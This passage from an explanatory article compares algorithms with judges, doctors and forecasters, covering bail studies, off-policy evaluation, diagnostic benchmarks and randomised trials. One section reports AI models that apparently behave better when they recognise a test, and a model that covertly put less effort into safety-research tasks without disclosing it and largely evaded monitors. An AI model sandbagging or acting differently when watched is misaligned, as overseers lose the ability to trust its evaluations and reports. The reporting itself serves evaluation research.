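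The method is limited because the program only adds detentions to a lenient judge's list. It never decides about the 10 people whom even the lenient judges detained, so the better result in this example comes from a lenient judge and a program working together. To estimate what would happen if the program made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes for detained people from those of similar people who had been released, then check how much the answer depended on those filled-in outcomes.

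In their simulation, replacing judges entirely with the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with the same amount of crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, which is the risk New York judges are supposed to weigh. In a closely related sample of New York cases, judges released 72 per cent of defendants, and 15.1 per cent of those released missed court. At those rates, the change would mean at most about 27 fewer defendants missing court, or about 117 fewer detained, for every 1,000 defendants.

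Holding one kind of error fixed avoids having to choose ℓ, but judges might still have been pursuing an aim the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups evenly. Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These results rule out the most likely alternative aims as an explanation for the algorithm's advantage, though a judge could have had others.

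The remaining assumptions concern people who were detained. Random assignment makes the comparison between lenient and strict judges credible, but it provides little evidence about people whom nearly every judge detains. The 41.9 per cent figure depends on releasing many detained people safely, so it relies more on the imputed outcomes than the counting exercise does.

### How many judges make mistakes

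An algorithm's average gain over judges could come from a few bad judges, from small errors by all of them, or from judges whose preferences differ from the algorithm's. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that tries to separate mistakes from preferences by checking whether any preferences could justify a judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge cares only about a defendant's age and the chance that the defendant will miss court. However the judge weighs liberty against that risk, the judge will release defendants of a given age whose risk is below some cut-off and detain those above it. No group of released defendants should then miss court more often than a group of detained defendants of the same age would have. If released defendants with long records miss court 40 per cent of the time, while detained defendants of the same age with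 short records would have missed it at most 25 per cent of the time, no cut-off fits both facts. Private information cannot explain this pattern, because a judge who used it well would still keep the released group's average risk below the cut-off and the detained group's above it.

The "at most" figure comes from the lenient judges' decisions. In the example above, they released 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those missed court. Even if all 10 they detained would have done the same, no more than 28 in 100 would miss court if everyone were released. Nine of the defendants the strict judges released missed court, so at most 19 of the 40 they detained would have done so, or 47.5 per cent.

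Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the city's 25 busiest bail judges, who heard 243,118 of the studied cases from 2008 to 2013. When each judge was tested separately, about half failed. One or two failures in 25 tests would be likely by chance, and correcting for this lowered the share to between 20 and 32 per cent, depending on which preferences the analysis allowed. When the outcome was either missing court or being arrested again, at least 64 per cent failed.

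The judges erred by reacting too little to differences in risk, so they treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. Every judge's largest error fell in the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants. Every judge passed when Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the cases in between.

This test assumes that nothing outside the recorded facts changes how bad the judge thinks detention would be. A single parent with nobody to look after the children, for example, may be more likely to miss court, but jailing them may also do more harm. A judge who released such parents despite knowing the risk would look, in this test, as if they had misjudged it. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge the problem and describe their results as a joint test of the judge's predictions and their assumption about the judge's preferences.

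Rambachan's findings on replacing judges are less favourable to machines than the count of mistaken judges might suggest. Rambachan compared judges who had failed the test with a statistical rule that took over all their cases, scoring each side by the worst result consistent with the data. The rule did better for most values of the relative weight given to a needless detention, but for weights between 0.3 and 0.8 it did no better or did worse. There was a clear improvement from using an algorithm only where the mistakes occur, which in New York would mean the algorithm decides for the safest and riskiest defendants and judges decide for those in the middle. This evidence therefore supports dividing the work more strongly than it supports full automation. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so the same judges might not fail the same test today.

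### Judges who overrule the machine

In many American courts, a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and may reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies one of the first large cities to work this way. It compares each judge's record with that of the algorithm alone at the same release rate, so that judges don't look less skilled merely because they are more lenient than the algorithm.

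Selective labels are a problem here too, because the algorithm would have released some people the judges detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated how those people would have behaved by extending a trend across judges. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, 10 per cent of those released get into trouble when judges release 80 per cent, and 11 per cent do when judges release 90 per cent. A straight line through those points gives 12 per cent for a judge who released everyone. This estimate assumes that cases are randomly assigned to judges and that the line continues beyond the most lenient judge. Curved trends gave similar answers, as did an alternative that extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and set limits on the possible results beyond that.

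On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked cases to overrule at random. The other tenth beat the algorithm and were also fairer by the study's measures.

This quantifies Meehl's broken-leg argument. Some people do spot the exceptions, but most who think they can are wrong. The successful judges resembled the others in age, politics and years on the bench, and used the recorded facts in much the same way, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges put more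 weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

A court could let only the successful tenth of judges overrule the algorithm, but it would first need enough cases to identify them reliably. The study also accepts the legal aim of bail, which is reasonable in a city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It cannot replace an experiment like the Wisconsin trial, which randomly assigned whether the judge saw the score, because it infers the algorithm's performance from old records.

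Researchers can try to measure how much judges rely on facts outside the file. Manchanda and colleagues fitted small decision trees to the rulings of each of the 21 Texas magistrates in their study. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has an earlier warrant. With at most five questions in a chain, the trees reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions made by each of 17 of the magistrates.

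That figure overstates how well the trees predict rulings. Before fitting them, the researchers removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18 per cent of the total and as much as a third for some magistrates. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66 per cent of rulings before the removal, and a tree fitted afterwards matched 92 per cent. The magistrates also refused release on a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, so a tree that always predicted refusal would have scored well.

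The removed cases matter most for the problem of selective labels. In one pair of family assaults that looked alike in the data, the magistrate released one defendant but refused to release the other because the second attack was more brutal. The repair described earlier can lead an analyst to assume, wrongly, that two such defendants are equally dangerous. The decision trees also predict rulings rather than behaviour after release, so even a perfect tree could not show whether the magistrate was right.

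### Comparing doctors with a curve

Medical records sometimes avoid the problem, because the outcome becomes known whatever the doctor decided. The usual tool for such comparisons is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a program raises a warning at a lower risk score, it flags a larger share of the patients who will have the bad outcome (the true positive rate) but also a larger share of those who will not (the false positive rate). The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the area under this curve.

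A doctor's past diagnoses appear as a single point on the same chart. If that point is below the curve, the program has a cut-off at which it catches more cases than the doctor with no more false alarms.

Researchers have often plotted the average of many doctors, found it below the machine's ROC curve and concluded that the machine was more skilled. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, show that averaging alone can produce this gap. For example, suppose a program's true positive rate is the square root of its false positive rate, and two doctors are exactly as good as the program, so both are on its curve. The cautious doctor flags many patients, with a false positive rate of 0.64 and a true positive rate of 0.80. The relaxed one flags few, with rates of 0.04 and 0.20. Their average has a false positive rate of 0.34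 and a true positive rate of 0.50. At the same false positive rate, the program's true positive rate is 0.58, so the average doctor looks worse than the program even though neither doctor is.

This happens because the curve bends, so the midpoint between two of its points lies below it. Doctors may choose different cut-offs because they fear lawsuits, earn more from treating or face pressure from patients. Differences in incentives can therefore look like a lack of skill. A single doctor who is stricter with some patients than with others can also fall below the curve. In principle, the right mix of cut-offs could explain any point below it.

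Feng and colleagues therefore compare the program with one doctor at a time, and assume that each doctor applies the same cut-off to all patients. They also allow for chance, because a doctor's rates come from a limited number of cases and the true point could be anywhere in an oval region around the measured one. Their stricter test takes the lowest false positive rate and the highest true positive rate found anywhere in that region. If even this combination is below the curve, the program replaces the doctor. Their other test is Bayesian. It starts from a prior belief about the doctor's rates and updates it with the recorded cases. The program replaces the doctor if some single cut-off has at least a 95 per cent probability of beating the doctor on both rates.

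They applied both tests to free health checks that the Chinese government offers couples planning to have a child. Doctors judged whether each pregnancy would be risky, and the records show whether the birth was normal. About 5 per cent of births were abnormal. Across 1.1 million couples, the doctors flagged 28.4 per cent of those who went on to have an abnormal birth and 23.8 per cent of those who did not, which is only slightly better than flagging couples at random. The program was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its AUC was about 0.69, so it did not predict abnormal births very well either.

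Under the stricter test, the program replaced 175 of the 584 doctors with more than 300 patients, or 30 per cent. Under the Bayesian test, it beat 46.1 per cent of them. Giving those doctors' cases to the program and leaving the rest alone raised the true positive rate by 46.6 per cent and lowered the false positive rate by 10.1 per cent in cases set aside for testing. The program replaced 51.2 per cent of doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with 39.8 per cent of those who had worked only in county hospitals.

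The other 53.9 per cent of doctors were not necessarily better than the program, because many kept their place only because there was too little evidence to judge them. The typical doctor had about 400 cases in the data used for the comparison, which at a rate of 5.4 per cent means about 22 abnormal births. With so few, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28 per cent could easily appear to catch anywhere from 10 to 45 per cent.

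A more awkward problem with the labels is that a doctor's warning can change the outcome. A doctor who warns a couple may persuade them to change a medicine or treat an infection, and the baby is then born healthy. In the records, that warning counts as a false alarm. Couples who took a warning seriously enough to postpone pregnancy may be missing from the data, because the sample includes only those with a recorded birth outcome. Doctors could therefore look less accurate because their advice worked. Feng and colleagues have good evidence that the program predicted births better than many doctors did, but replacing the doctors' warnings might have effects that these records don't show.

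### Reweighting the records

When a decision changes the outcome, the analyst needs to estimate what the new decisions would have brought about. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would have done from records made under another rule ("policy" is the field's word for a decision rule). The basic method counts some past cases more heavily than others. Each case gets an importance weight:

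w = (probability that the new rule picks the recorded action) / (probability that the old rule picked it)

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 per cent of patients with a certain set of symptoms, and a new rule would give it to all of them. To estimate survival under the new rule, we give each treated patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. If 200 of 1,000 such patients had the drug and 150 of those survived, the estimate is 5 × 150 / 1,000, or 75 per cent. With only one kind of patient, this is the same as the survival rate among the treated. When there are thousands of kinds, treated at different rates, the weights make the treated group match the original mix of patients.

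The method works because the old rule's probabilities cancel. If the old rule picks action a with probability b(a), the new rule picks it with probability e(a), and the average outcome after it is Y(a), then the weighted average comes to

Σ b(a) × [e(a)/b(a)] × Y(a) = Σ e(a) × Y(a)

which is the new rule's average outcome. For this to hold, the analyst must know the old probabilities, and the old rule must sometimes have picked every action that the new one would pick. No unrecorded fact may have influenced both the action and the outcome. In bail, these are the same conditions that would fill in the missing labels.

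### What a guarantee costs in cases

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, adds a confidence bound to this estimate, which gives the nearest thing to a statistical proof that a new rule beats the present one. The user sets a required level of performance, such as that of the current staff, and an acceptable risk of error, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm uses part of the records to find a promising rule and the rest to test it. It returns the rule only if the lower bound on its performance clears the required level, and otherwise returns none. With the risk set at 5 per cent, the chance of returning a rule that falls short is at most 5 per cent.

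Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a simple version of such a bound. Take n independent quantities that all lie between 0 and b. The probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²/b²)

Score each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and suppose that no weight exceeds 10, so that a weighted outcome lies between 0 and 10. Treat the human average as known, at 0.78, and suppose the estimate for the machine is 0.80. To be 95 per cent confident that the machine is better, we need the expression above to equal 0.05 when t is 0.02. Solving for n gives

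n = b² × ln(20) / (2t²) = 100 × 2.996 / 0.0008 ≈ 374,000 cases

The largest weight matters a lot because it is squared. If the new rule always takes one particular action, the largest weight depends on how rarely the old rule took that action.

| Lowest chance that officials took the action the machine prefers | Largest weight | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always took it | 1 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 15,000 |
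| 1 in 10 | 10 | 374,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 37 million |

So records say most about machines that decide much as people already do, and least about those that would change a great deal.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate of the number of cases needed because it allows for the worst possible spread of values. If the machine's average outcome is 0.80 and no weight exceeds 10, the variance of the weighted outcomes is at most 7.36, and the usual normal approximation needs only about 50,000 cases. Thomas and colleagues also used tighter bounds than Hoeffding's. But 374,000 cases are enough only if the estimated gain is 0.02 or higher, which happens about half the time when the true gain is exactly 0.02. To be 95 per cent sure of passing the test, a researcher would need about 1.5 million cases under Hoeffding's inequality.

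Searching for the rule further increases the number of records needed. An analyst who tests 500 candidate rules on the same records, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of approving any bad one, can allow each only a 0.01 per cent chance. The number of records needed then rises from 374,000 to about 1.15 million. Thomas and colleagues avoid this increase by splitting their data.

New York's courts made about 758,000 bail decisions in the five years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, so the number of decisions alone would not rule out such a guarantee. The probabilities are harder to obtain. One of the applications in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* was digital marketing, where software chooses what each visitor sees and can log the probability of each choice. Judges do not record a defendant's chance of release, so an analyst has to estimate it from the recorded facts, and the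 95 per cent guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to show from records that a machine treats patients better than doctors do concerned sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), by Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and colleagues, describes a system that recommends doses.

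The system was built from the records of about 17,000 admissions to intensive care units at one American teaching hospital. A computer sorted the patients' conditions, measured every four hours, into 750 states, and the treatments into 25 combinations of doses. It estimated from the records how patients moved between states, then calculated which doses would give the best chance of survival. ACAS X uses the same kind of model, but here the probabilities of moving between states came from patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. In about 79,000 further admissions to 128 hospitals, off-policy evaluation estimated a higher value for the system's treatment choices than for the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

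That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Patients whose treatment matched a rule of never giving vasopressors would also have had low mortality, because doctors withhold these drugs from people whose blood pressure is adequate. Omer Gottesman, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues warned of this kind of confounding in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They also warned of errors from the way analysts summarise a patient's history and from the instability of the weighted estimates.

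The instability comes from making many decisions in a row. The weight for a whole course of treatment is the product of the weights at each step. If the new rule prescribes one exact dose each time, a patient counts only if the doctors gave that dose at every step. Suppose the doctors match the rule 70 per cent of the time at each step. Over 18 four-hour steps, the share of patients who match throughout is 0.7 to the power of 18, or about 0.16 per cent, which is five or six of 3,400 test patients. Analysts can soften the rule so that near matches count a little, or divide by the total of the weights to steady the average, but the estimate still depends on a few patients.

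Collecting more patients would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't correct for facts that doctors act on and don't record. For example, 1,000 patients might look identical in the database, although a doctor at the bedside can see that half are gravely ill. A drug cuts mortality from 50 to 40 per cent in the grave cases and from 12 to 10 per cent in the mild ones, so it helps both groups. Doctors sensibly give it to 400 of the grave patients and 100 of the mild ones. In the records, 34 per cent of treated patients die and about 20 per cent of untreated ones. Off-policy evaluation would wrongly indicate that withholding the drug saves lives. With a million such patients, the margin of error would be very narrow, and withholding the drug would pass a test based on a Hoeffding bound even though it causes more deaths.

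Komorowski and colleagues had also chosen their system from 500 candidates because it had the highest lower bound on estimated performance. This risks the optimiser's curse, in which the top candidate's estimate tends to be too high because it was selected partly by luck. Testing the system on patients from other hospitals was the right way to address that problem, but it didn't address confounding, because doctors in all 128 hospitals would have given more drugs to the patients who looked worse.

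Russell Jeter, Christopher Josef and colleagues questioned the original paper's claim in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* (2019). They looked at the doses the system would have given to individual patients, which is a useful check because a doctor can recognise a dangerous recommendation that is hidden in an average. But a doctor's disapproval can't settle whether the system's doses are better either, since the original claim was that doctors often choose the wrong dose. The system may have found better treatments, but these records could not show that it had. To produce records that could, a hospital would have to choose some doses at random and record the probability of each choice.

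## Tests on prepared cases

Old medical and court records don't show what would have happened if the machine had made the decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a machine and a group of professionals the same cases, with answers that are known or soon will be. But somebody has to choose the cases, decide what counts as a right answer and set the conditions people work under, and each of these choices can widen or narrow the measured gap between the machine and the professionals. The answers may also have been in the machine's training data.

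### Diagnosing hard cases

*The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case conferences, which are detailed reports on patients who were hard to diagnose. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into a question-and-answer game. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full file reveals only what the player asks for, and makes up a plausible result if the file has none. A second model grades the player's final diagnosis against the published one, and passes it if it would lead to largely the same treatment. Each test has an estimated US price.

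Microsoft's entry, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it got 80 per cent of cases right at about $2,400 each. Several panels run in parallel got 85.5 per cent right at about $7,200 each. The 21 British and American doctors averaged 20 per cent at just under $3,000 each, and the best of them scored 41 per cent. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 wrongly attributed the illness to an antibiotic, at a cost of $3,431, including a brain scan. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

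The doctors could not search the internet, because the answers are online, and they were asked to finish as many cases as possible. They spent about 12 minutes on each. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test had also taken away the doctors' textbooks. A follow-up study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed part of this objection. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* reports that doctors scored 22 per cent without reference works and 36 per cent with books and the internet, while the machine scored 83 per cent. Access to these sources therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap.

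*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the follow-up also used 325 cases from emergency departments, on which the machine scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47. A separate study at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model and two experienced doctors the records of 76 real emergency patients as they stood at successive stages of care. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. *AI vs Doctors* (Divya, 2026) gives the scores.

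| Cases | Doctors | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Published hard cases, no reference works (2026) | 22% | 83% |
| Published hard cases, books and internet allowed (2026) | 36% | 83% |
| Selected emergency cases (2026) | 47% | 80% |
| Boston emergency records, on arrival | 50–55% | 67% |
| Boston emergency records, with more information | 70–79% | 82% |

The doctors and models differ between studies, but the machine's lead is smaller on cases closer to ordinary work. In the Boston study, when patients first arrived, the machine led the better doctor by about nine patients out of 76, which could be due to chance. Those doctors also had only text to work from. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) notes that a doctor at the bedside also uses images, sounds and the patient's manner.

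The human baseline in the Microsoft studies was a generalist working alone. Such cases normally go to specialists or a hospital team, which neither study tested. Nori and colleagues ask whether one doctor or a whole hospital is the fairer comparison. The results matter most for a remote clinic with one doctor and nobody to refer patients to.

The answers used for grading are fairly reliable for the published cases, which doctors had investigated at length, but less so for the emergency cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the recorded diagnoses and corrected 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, and those errors are large enough to affect the grade, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82 per cent on them. A machine that scored higher would be reproducing some of the hospital's mistakes.

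A model might have memorised published cases, so Nori and colleagues gave the doctors only the 56 newest ones, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on these as on the older cases, which is good evidence that memory did not explain the 2025 result. This safeguard is weaker for newer models. The follow-up also tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, after all 304 cases had been published. But Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 scored 72 per cent on its own, against 78.9 per cent for the older GPT-5, and a model that had memorised the answers should have scored higher.

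Much of the machine's success comes from the underlying model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, adding the panel of doctors to GPT-5 raised its score by only about four points but cut the cost of each case by about $3,000. With GPT-5.5, the panel added almost 15 points on the published cases and nothing on the emergency ones. A hospital can't assume that a result for one combination of model and software holds for another.

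Case writers also do some of the diagnosing. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), researchers gave o3 377 published cases, one event at a time. After the first event, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in only 27 per cent of cases, and its accuracy rose with each further event.

The published cases also include no healthy patients, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who visit a clinic with a certain symptom have a rare disease, and that two machines each detect 17 of them. The first also suspects the disease in 1 per cent of the others, so it flags about 27 people and is right about most of them. The second suspects it in 10 per cent of the others, so it flags about 115 people, and nearly 100 healthy people face further tests. Both machines would get the same score on a test that included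 only sick patients.

### Judges and the letter of the law

The right answer to a legal case, unlike a patient's disease, depends partly on what one wants from a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that others had run on 31 American federal judges. The subjects decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

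Their second experiment compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and an accident injures the friend. The court had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the governing law was a firm rule, such as always applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was a looser standard, such as applying the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute. GPT-5 followed the law every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

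That experiment counted any departure from the law as an "error", though Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows. The scoring therefore favours whoever follows the text most closely, and the dispute is over whether that makes a better judge.

Judges have good reason to apply the law strictly. People can plan when courts apply rules predictably, and a judge who bends the law for a sympathetic defendant treats less appealing defendants more harshly for no legal reason. But legislators write rules in general words before they know which cases will arise. A ban on vehicles in a park, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example, was presumably not meant to stop an ambulance.

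Suppose that in 5 of every 100 cases, following the letter of the law gives a result that the people who wrote it would reject. A machine that always follows the letter gets those 5 wrong. One judge departs from the letter in 15 cases, including 4 of those 5, and so makes 11 bad exceptions and misses 1 good one, for 12 errors. Another judge departs in only 6 cases, including the same 4, for 3 errors. The machine is better than the first judge and worse than the second. We can't tell from Posner and Saran's experiments which kind of judge is more common, because they counted every departure as a mistake. Their sympathy result does count against the judges, since how sympathetic the defendant was had no bearing on the legal question. Posner still doubts that strictness is enough, and asked in a 2026 lecture whether anyone would want law students as judges.

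Telling models to consider fairness changes their decisions, but seems to change them too much. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice they ignored the rules, whereas people weighed the two against each other. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid. If models decided cases, whoever wrote their instructions would therefore make much of the choice between law and justice that judges now make case by case.

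The results also depend on the model. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five systems whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, but Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time.

Models that ignore sympathy in one experiment can still be swayed by other irrelevant influences. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that five models were less swayed by prestige than people were, but more prone to the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged.

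These were also paper exercises, so the decisions affected no real defendant. The judges had no clerks to check the law and no lawyers to correct a misunderstanding. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because the war crimes case was adapted from a real one and the experiment on judges had been published years earlier. If its training data included that experiment, the model might have recognised the sympathetic details as a distraction planted by the experimenters.

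### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Questions about the future avoid two of these problems, because events determine the right answer and it can't be in the training data. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores the probabilities that AI systems give for future events as the results come in. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

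The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026 the top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecasters' median forecast still had the best overall score that month. Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 systems were ahead of that median in preliminary results.

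The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not answered the newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done. It accepts that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a firm that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving machines are being compared with a fixed set of old human forecasts. That set was also fairly small. Each forecaster answered 20 of the 200 questions, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) puts the average at eight answers per question. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

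The market questions have a further weakness, because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that repeated the price would have been hard to beat, so a tie on these questions may reveal little about either side's judgement.

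A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026 avoided the frozen baseline. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions over the same months, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. When Metaculus combined each side's forecasts, the bots finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 they had finished 20 points behind. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

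Neither result proves that the two sides are equal, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. Evidence of non-inferiority, meaning that one side is not worse by more than a set margin, would require fixing that margin in advance. Metaculus's interval would have passed with a margin of 5 points but failed with a margin of 3.

These contests are close to a professional forecaster's normal work, but further from an official's. A minister considering a tax rise needs to know what unemployment will be with the rise and without it, and only one of those forecasts can be scored. Skill at forecasting also does not by itself give a person or a machine a claim to govern.

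### Machine and professional together

Most hospitals and courts that buy such a system will leave a person in charge of it, so they also need to know how well the two perform together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with a machine did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the machine 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the machine 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Across the experiments, the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the machine, and worse than the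 machine alone when the machine was better.

Arithmetic explains part of this. In a yes-or-no decision, overruling the machine either corrects a mistake or creates one, so a person improves on the machine only if more than half of their overrulings are right. Suppose a doctor overrules the machine in 100 cases chosen at random. If the machine is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the doctor will on average correct 30 mistakes and create 70. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the doctor will correct 5 and create 95. A person therefore has to be better at picking out errors to improve on a more accurate machine.

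The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's models, but newer medical studies fit the pattern. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes two from Stanford. In the first, from 2024, a chatbot diagnosed cases more accurately than doctors did, even doctors who could consult it. The second used five cases about what to do next, such as whether to biopsy a lung mass at once or wait. The chatbot alone beat 46 doctors who had the internet and reference works, and another 46 doctors who used the chatbot matched it. So doctors in the second study, unlike those in the first, kept the chatbot's advantage, but they did not add to it.

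### When the machine knows it is a test

All these comparisons assume that a machine works the same way in a test as in use. Two reports from late 2026 give some reason to doubt this.

In October the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could mean that the newer models behave better in general, or only in situations they identify as tests.

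If a model can recognise tests, its error rate on them could be much lower than its error rate in use. Suppose it identifies 80 per cent of test cases as tests, and errs in 2 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Its measured error rate is 3.6 per cent. In a clinic, where nothing marks the cases as tests, its error rate is 10 per cent.

In November OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model put less effort into coding tasks described as safety research. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in those tasks, compared with about 16 per cent in matched tasks described as research on making AI more capable. The model's output did not disclose the reduced effort, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. An earlier model had shown almost no gap, so a good test result for one version is weak evidence about the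 next.

Neither report covered diagnosis or sentencing, and nothing in the medical tests suggests that a model held back or tried harder because it recognised an exam. However, a model could easily recognise a case conference from a famous journal.

An agency can reduce the problem by testing a system with the same forms and instructions its staff will use, and by rewording the task to see whether the score changes. A hospital could also have the system diagnose current patients without showing anyone its diagnoses, then score them once the true diagnoses are known. Since those cases would be the hospital's ordinary work, they would contain far fewer signs that the system was being tested.

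## Randomised trials

A hospital that scores a system's diagnoses without showing them to anyone learns how often they are right, but not whether patients do better when doctors act on them. To find that out, researchers have to give the system to some doctors or patients, chosen at random, and not to others. Random assignment doesn't depend on how ill a patient looks, and with enough cases it makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including facts that nobody recorded. The records behind the AI Clinician lacked this balance because doctors had given more drugs to the patients who looked more ill.

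Most trials compare people who have a machine's advice with people who don't. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this design works even where the law requires a human to make the decision. It tests whether R(human with machine) is below R(human), but it doesn't measure R(machine). Trials in which the machine decides alone are rare. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes something close to one, in which a system examined 900 people with diabetes for eye damage and no specialist checked its readings. It detected 87.2 per cent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. But the trial compared the system's results with targets fixed in advance for the American regulator, not with the results of doctors examining a comparable group.

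### Bail hearings in Dane County

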